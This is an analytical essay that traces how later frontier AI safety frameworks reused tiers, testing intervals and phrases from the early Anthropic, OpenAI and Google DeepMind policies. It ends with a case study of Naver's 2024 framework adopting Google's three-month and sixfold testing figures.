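# Textual borrowing from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in later frontier AI safety frameworks

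## The three early policies and what the Seoul signatories promised

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks. Thirteen of them had no detailed policy yet, but they could read the three already published. Several of the frameworks they later published repeat the tiers, numbers and sometimes phrases of those early policies. It is harder to establish whether the companies that copied the wording also adopted the practices.

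### The if-then design

Much in the early policies follows from the consequences of someone stealing a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic (2023) estimated in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that someone with the weights could almost certainly undo a model's safety training for less than 1% of the model's original training cost. A company therefore has to prevent misuse of the model it runs, through refusals, filters and monitoring, and also keep the weights from being stolen, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters.

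A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A mitigation level is one in a series of increasingly strict sets of safeguards, either against misuse or against theft. Under an if-then rule linking the two, if tests show that a model has reached the threshold, or is about to, the company must not train it further or release it until the matching safeguards are in place. The demanding requirements apply only once a test comes out positive, so the design is attractive partly because a company can commit to it without predicting when dangerous models will arrive.

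The policies therefore depend heavily on the tests. A model can gain abilities between rounds of testing, so Anthropic and Google set their warning thresholds low enough to leave a safety buffer. All three companies also promised to test again whenever effective compute had grown by a certain factor. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

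### Tiers, grades and ladders

Anthropic modelled its tiers loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and called them AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 covers models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous ability, and Anthropic put its own Claude 2 there. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

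Each ASL sets both security and deployment safeguards. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that even states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It left ASL-4 undefined but committed to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

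OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has grades of risk where Anthropic has tiers of safeguards. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN threats the scale runs roughly like this:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
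- **Medium:** it gives meaningful help to existing experts who want to create a known threat.
- **High:** it gives such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.
- **Critical:** it gives such help to anyone at all, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment.

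OpenAI planned to score every model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the second score was "medium" or below in every category, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. Security requirements depended on the first score, which makes sense, since the model without safeguards is closer to what a thief would end up with. OpenAI also printed a sample scorecard with placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" instead of results.

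Google DeepMind separated the two kinds of safeguard. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0, defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google identified the main ways a model could cause harm, then determined the minimum set of abilities each required. The framework has seven CCLs in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One is the ability to help an amateur carry out severe cyberattacks of the kind that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

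Beside the CCLs stand two separate ladders. The security ladder has five rungs, from 0 ("status quo") to 4 ("advanced protection"), and for each rung above zero Google gave a rough equivalent on the scale that RAND, an American research institute, uses to grade the protection of model weights. The deployment ladder has four:

- **Level 0:** ordinary safety training and filters.
- **Level 1:** the full set of usual industry safeguards, aimed at the dangerous capability in question.
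- **Level 2:** a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the safeguards are strong enough, which a red team (testers who play the attacker) checks before release.
- **Level 3:** high confidence that nobody can get at the capability at all. Google called the technical means for this an open research problem.

Google had not yet matched its mitigation levels to its capability thresholds. It listed that as future work, along with most of the detail of its mitigation plans. A company that borrowed these levels in 2024 was therefore borrowing safeguards that Google had not yet assigned to any particular danger.

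The three policies also had links to one another and to ARC Evals, the model-testing group now called METR. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with substantial advice on its policy. FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to an outline that ARC Evals published in September 2023, and Google cited both earlier policies and thanked METR. Some of the wording carried over too. Anthropic had divided the dangers into those that come from "active use" of a model and those that come from "merely possessing" one. Three months later, OpenAI divided its safeguards into those for "active use" and those for "possession". OpenAI also invited imitation by encouraging the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches.

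### When to test again, and when to stop

The companies chose different numerical thresholds for repeating their tests, and a specific number is easier to trace from one document to another than a general idea.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute before a new test | 4x | more than 2x | 6x |
| Fixed period between tests | 3 months | none as a rule (monthly in one example scenario) | 3 months of fine-tuning |
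| Safety buffer | 6x | no figure | at least 6x |
| If safeguards are not ready | pause training | no deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" | put the model on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |

Anthropic and Google both use the figure 6x, but for different things. For Anthropic, it is the size of the buffer, meaning that tests should trigger a warning while a model is still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly fails to trigger the warning is tested again after at most a fourfold increase, at about two thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves some room. For Google, 6x is the interval between tests, and the buffer is designed to be at least as long, which leaves less room or possibly none. Google may have taken the number from Anthropic's buffer, but it gives no source. A later framework that calls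 for new tests at every sixfold increase therefore matches Google's rule, not Anthropic's.

Anthropic and Google also defined effective compute differently. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique. Google described a single measure combining model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

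METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which sets excerpts from the three policies side by side, also credits all three with testing at regular intervals. That seems generous to OpenAI, which promised to test "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, but set no fixed interval. Its policy mentions monthly tests only in an example scenario, where the Preparedness team keeps evaluating a model that it expects to reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity.

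Anthropic made the strongest commitment to stopping. If a test indicated that a model might have reached the next level's threshold and the security for that level was not ready, the company would pause training and find out whether the warning was justified. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its senior executives would consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was racing towards a global catastrophe. OpenAI's written limits were firm, but its leadership made the final decision and the board could reverse it. Google's rule was the weakest of the three because its second half allowed the company to respond with better tests instead of stopping.

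The policies also assign responsibility differently. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer and required its board to approve any change to the policy. OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group and planned safety drills at least once a year. Google's first version named no responsible officer or committee, so later companies could not use it as a model for their internal governance.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

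The text that the companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 is short. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. They also gave eight numbered undertakings:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
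2. Set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
3. Explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
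5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. Keep to undertakings 1 to 5, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources that this takes.
7. Be open with the public about how they carry this out, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework, if they do at all.

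The word "intolerable" was new in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had written about "catastrophic" risk, and Google about "severe" risk, a term the Seoul text also uses. Under the commitments, each company decides which risks it would not tolerate, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A signatory may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, but it may instead use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

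The text's omissions matter at least as much for tracing copies. It has no tiers, named levels or testing interval, does not mention effective compute, and sets no standard for weight security beyond the word "robust". A company could meet all eight undertakings without any of these. If a company's framework has a four-step deployment ladder or a sixfold testing rule, the company either devised it or took it from another source.

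The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Canada:** Cohere.
- **France:** Mistral AI.
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics.
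- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.
- **China:** Zhipu.ai.

Some people quoted in the same announcement expected the frameworks to become more alike, and welcomed it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the commitments would speed up the creation of shared standards. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds to be interoperable between companies. On that view, some repetition means the agreement is working as intended, as long as the companies actually do what the repeated text describes.

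The original deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added four companies to the list of signatories three days before the summit. These were Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Of the four, at least Magic already had a policy, since METR had noted its "AGI Readiness Policy" in August 2024.

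### Versions and dates

Copies can be dated by the version they resemble, so the order of publication matters. Anthropic keeps a public list of its versions, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ends with one. Together with the Seoul dates they give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
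| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| By August 2024 | Magic, AGI Readiness Policy |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 |
| 7 February 2025 | Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI join the commitments |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens: deadline for the frameworks |
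| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |

A company drafting for the Paris deadline could consult two versions of Anthropic's policy but only the beta of OpenAI's. Google's second version appeared six days before the summit, so most drafts must have relied on its first.

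All three policies have changed a great deal since then. By version 3.1, Google had dropped the sixfold testing interval and the numbered deployment levels. It now tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests later versions again if they have gained meaningful new abilities. It replaced the deployment levels with a review process in which it develops safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Google has also added a lower set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Its security levels now follow RAND's numbering directly. A framework with a sixfold testing interval or deployment levels from 0 to 3 therefore derives from Google's 2024 version, regardless of when it was published.

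OpenAI's second version kept only the top two of the four grades, high and critical. It also replaced the scorecard with two kinds of report, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Capabilities Reports record whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports cover how well the protections work. For models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses alongside the first.

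Anthropic made the largest break. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also said that risk governance should be "exportable", which reads like another invitation to copy. In version 3.0, the main parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with outside review, while the ASLs have moved to an appendix. A personal commentary published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic released four more versions between April and July 2026. It also updates the roadmap separately. According to Anthropic's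 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company removed a goal on automated red-teaming on 19 October 2026 because it had met the goal early.

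## How to tell copying from a shared source

Two frameworks may resemble each other because one company copied from the other, because both worked from the same outline, or because both were following the Seoul commitments. Anyone comparing them therefore has to establish whether a company borrowed a feature at all and, if so, from whom.

How strongly a shared feature suggests copying depends on how likely the company would have been to include it anyway. Suppose nine in ten companies would have included it without seeing anyone else's policy. The feature is then at most about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely to appear in a copied framework as in an original one, so its presence is almost no evidence of copying. If only one company in a thousand would have come up with it independently, the ratio can be as high as 1,000.

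Identifying which document a company copied from requires knowing where else the shared feature appears. If two earlier documents contain the same unusual sentence, a company that repeats it has almost certainly copied it, but could have taken it from either one.

### Measuring copying in trade treaties

The political scientists Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, measured this kind of copying in 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. They compared each agreement with the ones that already existed, for a total of 22,351 pairs. They first removed most of the annexes and the opening and closing sentences, which contain names and dates. Their software counted every run of five or more identical words as a match.

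The median treaty took 69% of its text from a single earlier one, and the most common result was between 85% and 89%. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99% the same. A later version of the study covered several hundred agreements. At least a hundred of them reused 80% or more of an earlier text, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019).

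The result doesn't depend much on the five-word rule. When Allee and Elsig counted only whole identical sentences in a sample of pairs, the overlap fell by about ten percentage points on average. For AI frameworks, though, five words is too few. The phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is five words long, and it is the standard name for a category of weapons. A match between frameworks should be closer to a full sentence before it is treated as strong evidence of copying.

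The study also shows that a high overlap score is evidence that negotiators reused text, but often doesn't identify whose text they reused. Most of the heavily copied treaties had a second-closest match that was nearly as close as the first, often above 80%. According to the study, such a treaty might look much the same even if its closest match had never existed. In nearly all of the most extreme cases, a country was reusing its own earlier text rather than copying someone else's.

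A mistake can be better evidence of copying than a high similarity score. For example, several annexes to a 2008 agreement between Canada and Peru contain the "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at the time and signed that agreement a week later. Nobody drafting a treaty with Peru from scratch would have written this, and a general template wouldn't have contained it.

PoliSciData, a political science website, summarises the published article as finding that governments with little capacity rely heavily on templates, while powerful states use copying to spread the rules they prefer. The 2015 version also suggests that countries in transition may have wanted to conclude an agreement quickly to signal that they were embracing the market economy. A company with a small policy team and a summit deadline might copy for similar reasons. Such copying need not be insincere,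 since reusing a text that already works can be sensible.

A second study, *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, covers 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009 and describes recycled language alongside provisions that the parties customised. A framework can likewise be a close copy in one paragraph and original in the next, so comparing passages makes more sense than giving the whole document one score.

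### Ranking the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence that one company copied from another looks like this:

1. A leftover that only makes sense in the other document, like the Colombian schedule. These are rare, but one is nearly conclusive.
2. A long run of identical words, about a sentence or more, not counting standard terms and names.
3. A distinctive number, if it has the same unit and the same purpose in both documents. The bare figure "6x" isn't enough, since Google and Anthropic used it for different things.
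4. A distinctive structure, such as a deployment ladder with four levels numbered from 0 to 3. The more arbitrary choices two structures share (how many levels, where the numbering starts, what each level contains), the less likely it is that two companies made them separately.
5. A feature that the Seoul text required of every signatory. On its own this proves nothing about copying.

A shared general outline is weak evidence that one company copied another's framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the typical framework as having four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. They note that the same four parts appear in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, two international standards for risk management. A company could have taken the outline from those standards.

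Weaker kinds of evidence can be more convincing in combination. A framework that repeats both of Google's testing triggers, the sixfold growth and the three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), is much stronger evidence of copying than one that repeats only one of them. This holds only if no third document contains the whole combination.

### METR and the origin of the early policies

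Dates can help rule out copying, since nobody can copy a text that doesn't exist yet, but publication dates can mislead when people have been sharing drafts or ideas. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week later. Anthropic's announcement said that ARC Evals had originated the broader framework, "which inspired our approach", although the dates alone would suggest that METR was the imitator. Anthropic also described its policy as being in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing.

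METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties. It proposed that a good policy should cover five things, and offered sample language for each:

- **Limits:** which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling up.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.
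- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its promises, and how it may change them.

It expressed hope that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within a few months, and that third parties would then compare and criticise the results.

Google was the most open about its sources. A footnote in its first framework lists the two earlier policies, METR's proposal, and a British government paper on emerging safety processes. The British paper is itself a shared source. Alaga and colleagues say it recommended seven practices for policies of this type, and they credit METR with a "crucial role" in popularising the idea.

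The three early policies are therefore not independent of one another, which limits what we can infer from a later resemblance. If a later signatory uses the if-then design, we can't tell from that alone which document it came from, because all three policies and METR's outline have it. To identify Google as the source, we need a feature that only Google had, such as its particular deployment levels.

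### Templates with blanks

METR later wrote templates for companies to fill in. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are still behind the best. It is undated but cites work from December 2024, so it appeared at most about two months before the Paris deadline.

The company starts by choosing limits for its models' scores on public benchmarks. For comparison, the template lists the scores of leading models, such as 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and leaves a blank for the company's own limit. It also leaves blanks for early signs of danger in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The company only has to keep running these tests as long as its models stay below every limit and it hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data. Once either condition fails, a stricter set of "Frontier Measures" takes effect.

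The core of the stricter set is a table that pairs each dangerous capability with security and deployment rules. The definitions of the thresholds are blank, but the safeguards are not:

| Capability | Security for the weights | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Stop theft by most cybercrime groups and insiders | Safeguards strong enough that malicious users gain no meaningful help |
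| Advanced cyberattacks | Study the danger first, then consider requirements | Consider safeguards, or access for verified users only |
| Automated AI research | Stop theft even by top-priority state operations | A published plan for alignment, and a safety case before internal use |

A footnote gives RAND's security levels 3 to 5 as a guide. The company also promises to repeat the full tests for any model with at least 4x the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months. It must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate. An outside organisation audits its compliance every year. Square brackets stand in for the names of the committee, the responsible team and the auditor.

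A company that filled in this document would seem to have borrowed from Anthropic, even if no one there had read Anthropic's policy, because its framework would have the same 4x interval and the same link between thresholds and weight security. Other details, such as the name "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" or the four-week limit, would suggest that the source was METR. If a later framework has the 4x interval but none of these details, the interval could have come from either Anthropic or METR.

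The next template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, dated 13 August 2025, was even easier to copy because it is in the public domain and comes as an editable Word file as well as a PDF. METR based it mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

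METR's sample thresholds are unusually specific. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security at RAND's level 3. For chemical and biological weapons, the company should also verify that thousands of hours of attacks by testers haven't produced a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. METR adds in brackets that the Code prescribes none of these thresholds or safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be sufficient. The numbers are therefore good markers of copying, because a company that repeats the eight-hour test didn't get it from the Code.

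The November revision of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes this sorting easier because a key shows which passages derive from the Code, which from a new California law and which from neither. The revision also calls for light tests each time effective compute doubles. In its August disclaimer, METR wrote that the template was not necessarily its ideal, but in November it wrote that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels and would not recommend it without the legal requirements. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that indexes company frameworks, describes both templates as illustrative only. The page also offers companies help with their policies, and METR and the French non-profit SaferAI helped G42 with its framework.

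### Twelve frameworks with common elements

METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is also a shared source. With the METR edition of August 2024, a drafter could read the key passages of the early policies without opening the originals. By December 2025 METR was comparing twelve frameworks under nine headings. It counted the following:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
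|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Weight security | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 |

Naver is the only company without weight security, and only Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lack capability thresholds. Full capability elicitation means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do, so that tests don't underestimate it.

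These numbers are weak evidence of copying. METR took its headings from the three early policies and later looked for the same things elsewhere, counting a framework if it had some text on the subject, however different that text was. For example, METR counts Anthropic, Magic and Meta as having capability thresholds, and all three worry about people without much expertise making biological weapons. But they describe the concern differently. Anthropic wrote about people with "basic technical backgrounds", Magic about a non-expert who can make a viable pandemic agent, and Meta about small cells of low or moderately skilled people carrying out laboratory work. METR cautions that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially.

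A shared sentence is better evidence of copying than a shared element, because writing a sentence involves many small choices of word, order and emphasis, and two people rarely make all of them the same way. Including an element is a single choice, and often the Seoul text already called for it. Safeguards, weight security and assigned responsibilities were in that text, and they appear in eleven or twelve of the frameworks. Capability elicitation wasn't mentioned there, and it appears in the fewest. This looks less like imitation than like companies working through a list of requirements. But the Seoul text also called for companies to be ready not to develop a model at all, and four of the twelve frameworks have no conditions for halting development.

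### The Frontier Model Forum

Some companies had another source of guidance, an industry non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. The three companies that wrote the early policies thus belonged to the same body as three that still had to write theirs. The other signatories, including all those outside the United States, had only the Forum's publications.

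The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* presents what it calls a preliminary consensus among the Forum's members. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* dates the brief to 8 November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline. The brief sets out five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. Footnotes match each component to the Seoul commitments, so a company could use the brief almost as a checklist. The Forum drew the components from those commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert input, and it also cited METR.

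The brief complicates the use of numbers as evidence. As examples of how often to assess risk, it gives "every 2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". These are the intervals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in that order, with the companies' names removed. From November 2024, then, a company could pick any of the three from one list:

| Interval | Early policy | Also available in |
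|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI, December 2023 | Forum brief, November 2024; METR template, November 2025 |
| 4x | Anthropic, September 2023 | Forum brief, November 2024; METR's pre-frontier template |
| 6x | Google, May 2024 | Forum brief, November 2024 |

The unit of growth can help identify a figure's source. The early policies measured growth in effective compute, while the Forum's brief refers to growth in capabilities. A framework that tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute is therefore closer to Google's text than to the Forum's. If the framework came out before November 2024, the Forum's brief can't be the source.

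Later documents also influenced the early companies. Google cited the Forum's brief in version 2.0 of its framework, and that brief drew partly on Google's version 1.0. In version 3.0, Google also cited the Forum's technical reports and METR's index. One of those reports, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), describes a two-stage system that members typically use. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and if it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When two members revise their frameworks in that direction, they may simply be following what they agreed on together.

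### From voluntary text to legal text

METR had hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would give regulators something to build on. Two years later the same components were in law, or close to it. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds, possibly in several tiers, that the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which pushes companies towards shared sources. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company may black out parts of the published framework, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but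 it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

The European Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Signatories promise to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted on the same site). They must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

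Much of this was familiar to the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the safety measures in the Code's third draft and collects relevant passages from documents that leading companies had already published. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several sets of rules, including SB 53, the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments. It finds that they share the same pillars, such as transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and that nearly all of them also require security measures such as protecting model weights.

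Companies now write their frameworks with these texts in front of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority. If two frameworks from 2026 both have risk tiers and a process for updates, the law is enough to explain the similarity. Borrowing is easier to trace in frameworks from 2024 and early 2025, because companies then had far fewer common texts to draw on and no legal duty to cover the same ground.

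## Naver's framework of 2024 and its replacement in 2026

Naver is a South Korean internet company whose services include a search engine and online shopping, and it builds its own language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. It announced its AI Safety Framework (ASF) on 17 June 2024, 27 days after the Seoul commitments and nearly eight months before their deadline. There was little to copy from, since METR's templates, METR's comparison of company policies and the Frontier Model Forum's brief all came out later. But Google DeepMind had published its framework a month earlier, and two of its numbers also appear in Naver's. Naver replaced the ASF in July 2026 with a document that contains neither number.

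### The three months and the sixfold increase

In May 2024 Google wrote that it aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". In the English text of its *AI Safety Framework*, Naver (2024) gives the schedule for frontier AI as "Every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x".

| | Google DeepMind, 17 May 2024 | Naver, 17 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
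| What has to grow sixfold | Effective compute | "Performance" in the English text, "ability" in the Korean |
| What the three months measure | Progress in fine-tuning | Calendar time |
| What the tests look for | Seven Critical Capability Levels | Signs that humans could lose control of AI |
| Safety buffer | At least 6x, or three months of fine-tuning | None |
| Strength of the promise | "aiming to" | "Our goal is to" |

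OpenAI's framework is an unlikely source, because it had neither figure. Anthropic's is harder to rule out, since a careless reader could have paired its three months with its sixfold safety buffer and overlooked its fourfold interval. Google's framework has both figures in one sentence and, like Naver's, uses them to decide when to test again.

Naver could have chosen the same two figures as Google by coincidence, but this is unlikely. The three-month interval is weak evidence of borrowing, because companies do many things quarterly. The sixfold increase is stronger evidence, because six is a less obvious choice than two, five or ten. Suppose, for illustration, that one company in three would have chosen quarterly tests without seeing Google's text, and one in fifty a sixfold increase. If the two choices are independent, about one company in 150 would have made both.

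The units don't match, which somewhat weakens the case for borrowing. But Google describes effective compute in a footnote as "a measure of the performance of a foundation model", and someone simplifying that for a general audience could easily have written "performance".

Naver doesn't credit Google or anyone else for the figures, and it links only to its own Korean datasets. Naver (2024) comes closest to naming a source in the Korean version, where it writes that it is developing the framework in line with global trends. An earlier Korean framework is also unlikely to be the source, since The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* describes Naver's framework as the first attempt of its kind in the country.

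The framework and Naver's announcement of it are both dated 17 June. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, writes instead that Naver unveiled the framework at the Seoul summit, which would have left only four days to borrow from Google. Naver has since edited the copy on its website. The cover names the AI Safety Center as the responsible body, and Naver only set up that centre in March 2026. But the two numbers were in the original version, because both are in the June announcement. Naver (2024) repeated them in an English web edition dated 7 August.

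### Six times what?

A company can only estimate effective compute, but it is a defined quantity. Performance has no agreed unit, so whether it has risen sixfold depends on the scale the company chooses.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and its successor with twice as many. By then it has also improved its methods, so each operation achieves as much as three did before.

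| Measure | Old model | New model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2x |
| Effective compute (in old operations) | 1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6x |
| Score on an exam, out of 100 | 40 | 80 | 2x |
| Longest task it usually completes | 10 minutes | 90 minutes | 9x |

Google's rule calls for new tests here, since 2 × 3 = 6. The exam score has only doubled, and it could not have grown sixfold from 40 because the maximum is 100. The same is true of any model that already scores above 16.7. Measured by the length of its tasks, however, the new model is nine times better and should already have had its extra assessment.

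Naver seems to have noticed the problem. It suggests using approximate training compute as the measure, on the grounds that larger models are usually more capable. This makes the rule usable, but the measure leaves out improvements in algorithms, which effective compute is meant to include. In the example, training compute has only doubled, so Naver would not yet have to do an extra assessment. If it kept the new methods and increased training compute to six times the original amount, effective compute would have grown eighteenfold.

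This matters less than it might, because Naver also promised to assess frontier systems every three months, and its schedule, unlike Google's three-month rule, is not limited to fine-tuning. The sixfold rule could therefore only add assessments between the scheduled ones, and Naver's announcement describes the sixfold assessment as "extra". Steady growth would almost never trigger one, since performance would have to grow more than sixfold within a single quarter, or about 1,300-fold in a year (6⁴ = 1,296), so the rule could matter only if a far more capable model arrived all at once.

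### A testing schedule without a threshold

Google matched its testing interval to its safety buffer so that testing would give warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. Naver adopted the interval but not the threshold or the buffer, so its figure of six could as well have been three or ten. Its framework doesn't name a test for loss of control, a result that would cause alarm, or any specific action the company would take in response.

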